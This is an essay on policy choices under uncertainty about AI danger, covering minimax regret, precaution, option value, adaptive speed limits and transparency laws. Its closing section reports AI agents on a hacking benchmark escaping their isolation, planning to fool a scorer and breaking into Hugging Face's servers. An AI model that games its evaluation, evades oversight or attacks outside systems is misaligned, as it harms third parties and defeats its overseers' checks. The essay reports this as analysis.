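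Halting's largest regret rises from 40 to 900, so pacing becomes the rule's choice, even though the losses in the two original states haven't changed. A one-in-a-million chance of helping a careless rival has the same effect on that choice as an even chance. Under expected value, though, somebody who put the chance of danger at 20% would still prefer halting to pacing unless the chance of the rival state was above about 5%.

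Suppose the government instead leaves out the dangerous state, so that AI is either safe or a technology in which slowing down helps a careless rival. Observing is then the best option in both states and has no regret. So the same rule, with the same losses, can lead to halting, pacing or observing, depending on which states the government lists. Dominitz and Manski point out that in decision theory, the decision maker must draw up that list in advance. The argument is therefore often about whether a state belongs on the list, and evidence about what rivals would do matters more than the choice of decision rule.

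Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds a similar dependence in a more realistic model of AI pacing. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. It also promises to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. The regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is. Gan counts a promise as a guarantee only if the regulator can keep it at every level of productivity it can't rule out.

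In Gan's main scenario, safety research has to make the most advanced model about 57 times less dangerous than it would otherwise be. That would take at least 17.2 months, even if the company devoted all its computing power to it. Development can last at most 30 months (18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay). If safety research were only half as productive as the scenario assumes, it would take more than 34 months, and no policy could achieve both safety and a timely finish. A regulator that can't rule this out can't guarantee both. The scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so its figures are rough, but it shows why a regulator needs evidence about safety research as well as about the danger.

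### The precautionary principle

International lawyers deal with uncertain dangers differently, using the precautionary principle. Under a well-known version, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Unlike the minimax-regret rule, this version doesn't rank the measures a government could take.

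Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the principle already obliges governments to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They compare this to the position of small island states in the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, when an ambassador from Vanuatu said of conclusive evidence, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

Lawyers disagree about how much the precautionary principle requires. On a weak interpretation, a government may restrict an activity before it has conclusive evidence of harm. On a strong interpretation, a company must prove that its product is safe before selling it. Druzin and colleagues think it is logical to put this burden on AI developers, who should understand their own products best, but they acknowledge that shifting the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills on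 the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant but declined to shift the burden. The weak interpretation has more support, but it is compatible with almost every measure in the AI debate, from a disclosure law to a halt to development.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the strong version of the precautionary principle, calls it "literally paralyzing" in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) because regulation, inaction and everything in between can all create risks. A halt to AI might delay a cure for a deadly disease or help a careless rival, so a government that demanded proof of safety from every option couldn't choose a halt either. The minimax-regret rule avoids this paralysis because it compares the options with one another instead of testing each against a standard that none can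 meet.

Other critics think precaution exaggerates the dangers of AI. Druzin and colleagues quote John McGinnis, a legal scholar who argues that AI's benefits are certain, while there is no agreement that it threatens human existence. He would postpone rules aimed at that threat until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein, whose work McGinnis relies on, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That is a fair reply, but Sunstein also wants regulators to choose the least costly way of achieving their aim. His position supports taking the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that a halt is the right response.

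Sunstein's other work makes it harder to argue for intervention without considering how likely a catastrophe is. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls planning for the worst case "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. He makes exceptions, for instance where the worst cases are very bad and "not improbable". In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) says that people sometimes underestimate the expected cost of a catastrophe, and that politicians may delay when precautions cost money now but bring benefits much later. Both points are reasons to apply expected value properly, and they support early action on AI only to the extent that a catastrophe is reasonably likely.

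### Throwing away what people know

Savage recognised that his rule can waste good information. He imagined someone in the 1950s being offered an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. The rule recommends tossing a coin to decide whether to accept. But most people at the time would have thought betting against obsolescence a very sound investment, and they would have been right.

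He still thought the rule reasonable in some cases. If the chosen option's largest regret is small, and the other serious options could lead to far larger regrets in states that aren't far-fetched, a person may prefer the guarantee to an uncertain estimate of the odds. The AI example with two states meets this condition fairly well, since the largest regret is 40 for halting and 900 for observing. The example with the rival meets it much less well, because even the best option has a largest regret of 300. So the rule is most convincing when nobody can think of a serious way for intervention to backfire. By 1972, Savage had lost faith in all minimax rules and called them "ill-founded".

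Defenders of the rule can reply that using invented probabilities is no better than using none. Dominitz and Manski criticise researchers for assigning probabilities with little credible basis. This problem arises with AI. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, in a worked example, puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development goes ahead at full speed, while McGinnis doubts that there is an existential danger to regulate.

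Decision theorists can't settle the matter by proof either. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) explains that a person who follows one set of reasonable axioms must act as if maximising expected utility, while a different set of eight axioms leads to minimax regret. Dominitz and Manski agree that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in some, but this rule excludes none of the options in the AI example.

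But extreme uncertainty about a probability is different from total ignorance. A government that can't decide between 5% and 50% can still rule out one in a billion. In the two-state example, every estimate above 9.1% favours halting, so people who disagree widely may still reach the same conclusion. If their estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, they need some way to compromise.

### Compromise between people who disagree

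Savage suggested a version of his rule for groups whose members want the same things but disagree about the probabilities. Each member estimates how much worse each option is than the one they think best. The group then chooses the option for which the largest of these estimates is smallest.

Suppose Ann puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 1% and Ben puts it at 10%, and both accept the losses in the two-state example. Ann would choose to observe, because she estimates that pacing is worse by 3.9 and halting by 30.6. Ben would choose to halt, because he estimates that pacing is worse by 3 and observing by 54. Under Savage's rule they would settle on pacing, which isn't the first choice of either but doesn't seem a serious mistake to them.

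This is probably a better use of minimax regret than the original argument, because it takes everyone's probabilities into account. Pacing also looks attractive even if we set aside the worst case, because it is close to the best option on both estimates.

But Savage warned of two weaknesses. The rule is "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence whether one person or a thousand people hold it. It also gives people a reason to lie. If Ben claimed to put the chance of danger at 20%, pacing would seem worse than halting by 36 on his estimate. That is more than the 30.6 by which Ann thinks halting is worse than observing, so the group would choose to halt. Savage's group rule also can't resolve disagreements about AI that go beyond probabilities, such as how much a delay in medical progress matters.

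### An option that nobody would choose

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected that adding an option can change how minimax regret ranks the others. Savage compared this to a customer who switches from chicken to duck after hearing that the butcher also has geese.

This can happen with AI policy too. Suppose somebody adds a fourth option to the two-state example: subsidising AI companies and abolishing all safety rules. This option gains 300 if AI is safe and loses 2,000 if AI is dangerous. Its largest regret is 1,900, so the rule would never select it. But if AI is safe, the missed gain of 300 adds to the regret of every other option. Halting's largest regret rises from 40 to 340, while pacing's rises only from 300 to 310. Adding a reckless option that the rule rejects therefore changes the rule's choice from halting to pacing.

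*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* finds that this problem is very common with minimax regret. Savage replied that nobody claims the rule identifies the best option. He saw it as a rule of thumb for when people can't say what is best. He thought it might even be reasonable for a group to behave this way, as when a banquet committee is about to agree on chicken, learns that goose is also available, and compromises on duck.

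That defence works well for a compromise but poorly for an argument that governments should halt AI. If adding a policy that nobody should adopt can change the recommendation, the recommendation depends partly on who draws up the list. A campaigner for a halt should be able to explain why it is better than pacing without first restricting which other policies are considered. Comparing policies by expected value avoids this problem, because adding the reckless option doesn't change the expected loss of any other.

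### Tiny chances of vast losses

Expected value has its own problem, which is that a very unlikely outcome can decide the choice if the possible loss is large enough. If the loss from observing dangerous AI were 1 billion instead of 1,000, observing would be the worst of the three original options even if the chance of danger were only one in 10 million. The same reasoning could justify halting almost any technology that somebody can imagine causing human extinction. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance that the promise is true seems to justify handing over your wallet.

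Minimax regret is even more vulnerable, since a vast loss can determine the choice without any estimate of its probability. Savage excluded nearly incredible states, which helps, but somebody still has to decide which states those are. Ignoring every danger below a fixed probability can also be a mistake when there are many such dangers. If AI posed 100 independent dangers, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%.

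Many people who fear AI reply that the danger is not tiny. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey doesn't measure the danger, and researchers who think a catastrophe could happen may not think it likely. But it is much better evidence than the mugger's promise. Someone who bases a 10% estimate on it can argue for intervention using ordinary expected value.

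Anyone who counts tiny chances should also count the chance that powerful AI would prevent a catastrophe, a possibility Winter and Bullock raise against strict precaution. Vast losses are possible with or without restrictions, so the choice depends on which chance is greater. Judging that requires evidence about how AI is likely to behave and what a restriction would do.

### When a needless halt costs more than some benefits

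The regret argument is strongest if a needless halt does relatively little harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, now disputes that premise. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he thinks superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He prefers to compare building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, a common comparison.

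In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because it would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that it immediately kills everybody, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised average remaining life from 40 to only 60 years, the acceptable risk would fall to about 33%, which is still far higher than most people would accept from other technologies.

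The simple model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it, so it leaves out a temporary pause. Bostrom's more detailed models include one. In these models, going ahead at once is usually best if the initial risk is low. If the risk is higher, a delay is often best, typically of less than ten years. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. His position is therefore much closer to pacing than readers might infer from the 97% figure.

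Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are already alive. Extinction is a much greater loss for someone who also cares about everyone who might live in the future, and Bostrom notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be worthwhile from that perspective. He leaves a fuller analysis of it for later. Two people who agree about the dangers and benefits of AI can therefore still disagree about how long to wait if they disagree about whose lives to count.

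In the two-state example, halting has the smallest maximum regret until the loss from a needless halt exceeds 300, nearly a third of the loss from the catastrophe. Above that, the regret rule favors pacing. If the loss from a needless halt were 300, halting would have a better expected value than pacing only if the chance of danger were above about 49%, instead of 9.1%.

A halt could do that much harm if nobody ever lifted it. Governments might keep a ban in place long after researchers had learned to build AI safely, because officials feared blame for a disaster or because the ban protected powerful interests. Ball similarly warns that early rules could shape what remains possible later. Supporters of a halt reply that a future government could lift a mistaken ban, whereas nobody could reverse human extinction. This reply is strong for future generations but weaker for people who are old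 or seriously ill now, since a 20-year halt could deprive them of a cure as surely as a permanent one. A halt would be easier to justify if it had a fixed end date and governments could renew it only with new evidence, because that would limit the harm from a mistake.

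## Irreversibility and the value of waiting to learn

Supporters of a halt point out that a government could lift a ban later, which is an argument for keeping options open, as Collingridge advised. Economists have a way to calculate the value of doing so.

The method comes from disputes over wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry in the same year, studied irreversible decisions whose consequences people will understand better later. Suppose a government could turn a forest into farmland. It knows roughly what the crops would be worth, but not whether the forest contains a plant that could yield a valuable medicine. It can wait and still clear the forest next year, but once it has cleared the forest, it can't use anything it learns. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares clearing the forest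 now with preserving it forever, so it leaves out the value of being able to decide later, which environmental economists call "quasi-option value".

### A two-period example

The numbers in this example are invented. A new technology yields 10 per period for two periods. It has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it causes a loss of 200 in the second period instead of yielding 10. Nobody can withdraw it once a developer has built it, but if the developer waits for one period, researchers will find out whether it is dangerous.

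- Building now: 10 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 200) = −1
- Never building: 0
- Waiting, then building only if it is safe: 0 + (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 0) = 9

Waiting gives up the first period's benefit but keeps most of the second period's, and it removes the risk of losing 200. Someone who compared only building now with never building would overlook this option and reject the technology permanently.

This result depends on the step being irreversible. If the developer could undo it for 5 before any harm occurred, building now would be worth 10 + 9 − 0.5 = 18.5, about twice as much as waiting. The result also depends on learning something during the wait. If researchers had learned nothing after one period, building then would be worth 9 − 20 = −11. The developer would never build, and waiting would be worth 0.

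Research that provides only a little information may also be worth nothing. If it detected a danger 80% of the time, waiting would be worth 5. If it detected a danger only half the time, building after an all-clear would still lose 1 on average, so the developer would do better not to build at all.

Irreversibility doesn't always make waiting the best choice. If the chance of danger were below 5%, building at once would be best. At 7%, building now would be worth 5.3 and waiting 9.3, so the project would be worth postponing even though it looked worthwhile. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's similar point that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

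The correction for option value can also be small. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, in which option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. For AI, the equivalent questions are how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and estimating option value doesn't answer them.

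### Waiting to legislate and waiting to build

People on both sides of the AI debate use this reasoning, but they disagree about which step is irreversible.

In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies a closely related idea from finance to AI law. A "real option" is a firm's right, but not obligation, to make an investment later. Rinehart argues that lawmakers hold a real option too, because if they pass an AI law now, they lose the chance to write a better one after they have seen where problems arise. He wants them to count that loss against the law. He adds that waiting wouldn't leave AI unregulated, since he counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on it, and officials can also use consumer protection law and order product recalls.

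Rinehart's argument depends on laws being hard to repeal, but he doesn't discuss how hard it is. A legislature that could easily undo a bad law would lose little by passing it, like the developer who can undo a mistake for 5. The argument also depends on lawmakers having the same choices later, which they will have only if AI companies do nothing irreversible in the meantime. For existential risks, Rinehart argues that "detection is more important than prevention". But detection is useful only if somebody can still act on it, and it may require the disclosure and testing that some AI bills would make compulsory.

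Advocates of restraint treat building the technology as the irreversible step and want to wait before taking it. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe has the same form as the waiting option in the example. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

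A country can keep this option open only if its rivals wait too. A developer that waits while a rival builds gives up the first period's benefit without avoiding the danger. The American Enterprise Institute has cited the example of China's Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a superintelligence plan with more than $53 billion of investment shortly after the call appeared.

### Which step is harder to reverse?

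Governments do reverse AI rules, sometimes quickly. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it about 15 months later. Kolt and colleagues think the European Union's AI Act will be difficult to amend, although it contains mechanisms for changing some of its key provisions. They expect a broader law to replace the interim rules on generative AI that China introduced in 2023. Legislators keep the power to repeal a statute, but doing so can take years and much political effort, and a bad one may survive because nobody makes that effort.

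Whether a company can withdraw an AI model depends on how it released the model. If the model runs only on the company's own computers, withdrawing it can be much faster than repealing a law. Anthropic disabled its two most capable models for every customer within hours of a government order. But if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, anyone can copy them. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first Llama model. Within about a week someone had posted them online, and no takedown request could delete the copies people had already downloaded.

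Society can also come to depend on a model that its developer could technically switch off. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

Publishing a model's weights seems harder to reverse than almost any law, while offering the same model as an online service is often easier to reverse. Rinehart's reasoning is fairly strong against a detailed statute about products that companies can withdraw, but weak against a rule that delays publishing weights that criminals could use to attack hospitals.

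Repealing a law doesn't undo its effects, however, any more than withdrawing a model undoes a cyberattack. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy, where a government may be unable to recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, but the warming may be irreversible if it doesn't spend it. When both choices have irreversible effects, the theory doesn't automatically favour waiting, and the decision depends on how large the effects of each choice are.

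### Learning by waiting or by building

In the two-period example, knowledge arrives whether or not anybody builds the technology, which Fisher and Hanemann call "independent learning". They contrast this with cases where only development provides the knowledge, as when a company has to drill a well to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. They accept that having to develop in order to learn strengthens the case for some development, but the size of the effect depends on how large a trial has to be.

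Suppose that, in the example, only building the technology can reveal the danger, and that building it at a tenth of full scale is enough. The trial yields 1 in the first period. If the technology is safe, the developer expands it and gets the full 10 in the second period. If it is dangerous, the trial causes a loss of 20. The trial is therefore worth 1 + 9 − 2 = 8, almost as much as waiting was worth originally. This assumes that a small trial does proportionately little harm, which may be true of an AI tutor in a few schools but is much less plausible for a model that can escape and copy itself.

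Acemoglu and Lensman assume that time alone teaches. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. If μ<sub>0</sub> is the initial probability of such a disaster and λ is the rate at which it would appear, the probability after t years without one is

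μ(t) = μ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−λt</sup> / (1 − μ<sub>0</sub> + μ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−λt</sup>)

In the paper's main example, the initial probability that the new technology will cause a disaster is 20%, and if it will, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%. The sectors where the technology could do least harm adopt it first, and the others follow as society becomes more confident that it is safe. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate is 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it is 3.8%.

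Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. They assume that harm grows with the technology's capabilities, so a sector that can't switch back suffers more when the technology improves quickly. Faster growth also makes later benefits larger, so a short delay matters less. In sectors where the possible harm is smaller than the benefit, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

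These results are about how quickly people should use AI. The model assumes that the technology keeps improving whether or not anybody uses it, so the results have little bearing on whether to pause training. They fit better with keeping a technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster looks low enough, a policy discussed by Acemoglu and Lensman, who ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution.

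In the main model of *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that a regulator discovers harm only when people use AI. If they use a harmful AI at a quarter of its full scale, the regulator has a 25% chance of noticing the harm before the next period.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI yields 10 per period but does 100 of damage per period if it is harmful. A regulator that couldn't learn anything would allow AI only if the chance of harm was below 10%. If full adoption reveals after one period whether AI is harmful, and the regulator can then withdraw it, adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of harm of about 18%. The threshold is higher because the regulator risks only one period of damage and gets a second period of benefits if AI proves harmless.

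Gans also considers the case where nobody can reverse adoption. The answer then depends on whether the regulator starts as an optimist, who would allow AI without further evidence, or a pessimist, who wouldn't.

| How the regulator learns | Effect on early adoption if it is reversible | Effect on early adoption if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From people's use of AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, possibly faster for a pessimist |
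| From laboratory research | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

A pessimist may allow a little more AI because a small trial could go well enough to justify wider use, while an optimist becomes more careful because a large trial could leave society stuck with a harmful technology.

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, concludes that the case for a pause depends on learning about the harms during it, but makes an exception for people who are "really worried". The exception matters because Gans wrote mainly about harms such as job losses and misinformation, which society could probably survive long enough to correct.

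Acemoglu and Lensman lean towards delay and Gans towards speed largely because they disagree about how people learn about AI's dangers, which probably differs from one danger to another. Laboratory tests work well for medicines, and Gans accepts that they could work for some uses of AI. But such tests can't easily show how millions of people will change their behaviour. For example, an AI tutor might discourage students at first and later give them a better way to learn.

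Dangerous capabilities fall somewhere in between. OpenAI had to build Astra to learn that the model could break into well-defended systems, but the company learned this before release, without needing public use. A pause in training would have prevented this discovery. A delay between training and release would have kept the chance to learn while reducing the exposure.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

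Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by building and learning by waiting in one model. They make four main assumptions:

1. The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows for certain which.
2. A company can increase the technology's scale, in development or deployment, but can't reduce it again.
3. Both increasing the scale and letting time pass can reveal information, and the company knows at least as much as the regulator.
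4. The company is keener to take risks than society is, because it gets an outsized share of the gains or escapes some of the harm.

They recommend an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator revises as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might let a company double the computing power it uses for training this year, but decide next year's limit after seeing this year's tests. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now.

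Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy in their model gives society a better guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows and however keen on risk it is. If the company goes up to the limit, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the company stops short, it probably knows something that the regulator doesn't. The company is keener on risk than society, so anything that worries it enough to slow down is a good reason for society to want to slow down too. The regulator can therefore benefit from the company's knowledge without extracting it, which partly answers Hayek's objection that regulators know too little.

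They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to replace halfway through. That is attractive because the companies have loosened their earlier promises. But the companies blamed their rivals for those changes, and the model has only one company. It also assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale.

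The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because the regulator, unlike someone who uses minimax regret, still needs a probability that the technology is bad. The "worst case" covers only what the company knows and wants. If the regulator thinks AI is almost certainly safe, its speed limit could be so high that it never slows anybody down. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave democratic debate to decide where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, is fairly close to their idea. A fixed 14-day wait is further from it because it doesn't respond to what anyone learns.

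Koh and Sanguanmoo don't think their model supports the pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter called for in 2023. With hindsight, they write, the call "seems premature", because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. Their paper is dated 2 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked outside companies. The damage was small, so the incident doesn't clearly overturn their judgement.

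The absence of harm is weak evidence against the letter, though. In the two-period example, building now turns out well nine times out of ten and is still the wrong choice. How much people learned from building is better evidence, and it is consistent with Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too primitive to teach researchers much during a pause. Neither point rules out a speed limit now. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote the novelist Samuel Butler, who asked in 1872 whether the progress of machines should be "jealously watched, and checked while we can still check it". Butler went on to call for destroying the more advanced machines, but Koh and Sanguanmoo don't share his pessimism and say that we don't know.

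### How long to wait

Waiting can also give researchers time to make AI safer, even if they learn nothing new about how dangerous it was to begin with. Bostrom includes this in his models of when to launch superintelligence. In the simplest of them, people face a yearly risk of death of m<sub>0</sub> before the launch and m<sub>1</sub> after a successful one, and safety research reduces the risk of a fatal launch at a continuous yearly rate r. Launching maximises life expectancy once that risk has fallen to

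(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r)

With Bostrom's life expectancies of 40 years before the launch and 1,400 after it, m<sub>0</sub> is 1/40 and m<sub>1</sub> is 1/1,400. If research removes 20% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.22 and the launch should happen when the risk falls to about 10%. Below that level, deaths during another year of delay would lose more expected life than the research would save. Starting from a risk of 20%, it takes a little over three years to reach 10%, and starting from 50%, a little over seven.

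If research removed only 5% of the remaining risk each year, the best choice in the model would be to launch at a risk of about 32%, because waiting would achieve so little. Many people would draw the opposite conclusion and refuse to launch a technology that nobody was learning to make safe. The model gives this result because it counts only people who are alive now, all of whom will eventually die without the technology. Bostrom warns that his paper leaves out important factors that would affect the best timing.

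Bostrom's delays last years, while adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model takes decades, partly because they make different assumptions about what people could lose. In Bostrom's model, a disaster can take only the years people have left, however capable the AI is, whereas in Acemoglu and Lensman's the possible damage keeps growing as the technology improves. Waiting also does much more harm in Bostrom's model, since about one person in 40 dies each year.

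Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters as well as its length. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks, because researchers can then study the real system. He therefore favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until that point and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years.

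In one version, nobody knows at first whether the system's risk is 1%, 99% or something in between. Researchers run a new test each time they have reduced the risk by another 20%, and the chance of failing equals the remaining risk. A very dangerous system will usually fail several tests, but the tests can't reliably distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Like Koh and Sanguanmoo, Bostrom recommends a rule that responds to evidence instead of a fixed date.

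A late pause would be more informative than an early one, but developers would have to recognise the right moment and still be able to stop. That is harder if AI suddenly begins to improve much faster.

### When delay multiplies the harm

So far, each period of waiting has added about the same harm. But delay multiplies the harm in the spreading disasters that worry Kolt and colleagues. Suppose a malicious program infects 100 computers and the number doubles every day. After ten days it has infected 102,400. A safeguard that costs 1 per day would cost only 10 over that time, even if it proved unnecessary. A regulator that waited for complete information would have much better evidence by then, but much less chance of stopping the program.

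For this reason, Kolt and colleagues think regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence. They also point out that the case for a strong measure can weaken over time, even as the evidence for the danger improves, because the measure may no longer work. This reverses Rinehart's argument, since a legislature's option to act later isn't worth much if acting later will be useless.

The argument applies best to harms that copy themselves or spread between systems, and to safeguards that cost roughly the same each month. It doesn't apply to every intervention, because lost economic growth compounds too. If a halt kept an economy growing at 2% a year instead of 3.8%, output after 40 years would be about half what it could have been.

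Delay could also become more harmful if AI progress accelerates. If Congress takes three years to pass a law and the pace of progress doubles each year, AI will advance as much in that time as it would have in 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 years at the first year's pace.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Amodei thinks AI's help in building the next generation of models is the main reason progress has been so much faster since about the summer of 2026.

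AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research very much. If coding takes 30% of the time on a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 73% as long as before, because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for results. The share of code that AI writes, which Anthropic put at more than 80% in June, is therefore a poor measure of how fast AI is improving.

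Reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote for Kapoor and colleagues, but those papers aren't a good measure either. AI could greatly speed up research by helping people choose and run experiments, even if it couldn't write a good paper by itself.

Even if everyone agreed that progress had sped up, they could still disagree about why. Companies might simply have bought more computing power or hired more researchers.

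AI might also be responsible for much of the progress without speeding it up overall, for instance if research is getting harder and needs more help to continue at the same pace. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster over a year.

AI clearly does a great deal of the work at companies like Anthropic, but the evidence that it is accelerating overall progress comes largely from the companies' own reports. The argument that delay multiplies harm is therefore stronger for a spreading cyberattack than for AI development as a whole. A government that wants to wait for clearer evidence of whether development is accelerating would need frequent measurements from every leading company, since the pace could change well before Congress finished writing a law.

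## Whether transparency reveals dangers in time

Both observing first and preparing to intervene depend on getting warnings early enough to act on them. By December 2026, California's transparency law had been in force for almost a year, and several AI companies had disclosed serious incidents. Their experience gives some evidence about how well observation works.

### What developers must disclose

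SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that, according to National Law Review, must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, protect the weights of unreleased models and govern internal use of those models. A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The largest developers' reports must summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the part outsiders played, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

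Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

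New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it happened. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027, so nobody can judge its results yet. Illinois's SB 315 is a third state law of this general kind.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each of their most capable models by the time it goes on the market. They have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. The public may see only a summary of the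 framework and the model report. European regulators can therefore learn more than the Californian public does, and sometimes sooner than Californian officials.

Most leading developers now publish a framework, but those frameworks can still be poor. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which the bill defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The best-known accusation of a breach, against OpenAI in February, came from a campaign group, not the state. Outsiders also can't tell what the incident-reporting rule has revealed, because California won't publish information about the reports until 2027, and then only as anonymous totals.

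Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, who argue for resilience, also help produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40, from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The index had added new companies and changed its questions, so the fall doesn't prove that any company became more secretive. But developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. A regulator would need the information on computing power and use to judge how fast AI is advancing and what it is doing to society.

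### The attack on Hugging Face

During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw.

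OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some agents with impossible tasks found that they could leave messages in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They had also read the paper describing the benchmark and expected a scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had got the flag dishonestly, so they set out to fool it. OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully within a few hours of finding one another.

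Some agents went looking for clues about the scorer on Hugging Face. On 10 July one of them found working credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next day it used a malicious dataset to make Hugging Face's server return unrelated data, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but took part anyway. Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some of the company's source code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any software it distributed.

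The agents' code was running on Hugging Face's servers less than three days after the first message on the main board. A reporting deadline of 15 days, or even 72 hours, could not have stopped an attack like that, so incident reports are useful mainly for preventing later attacks.

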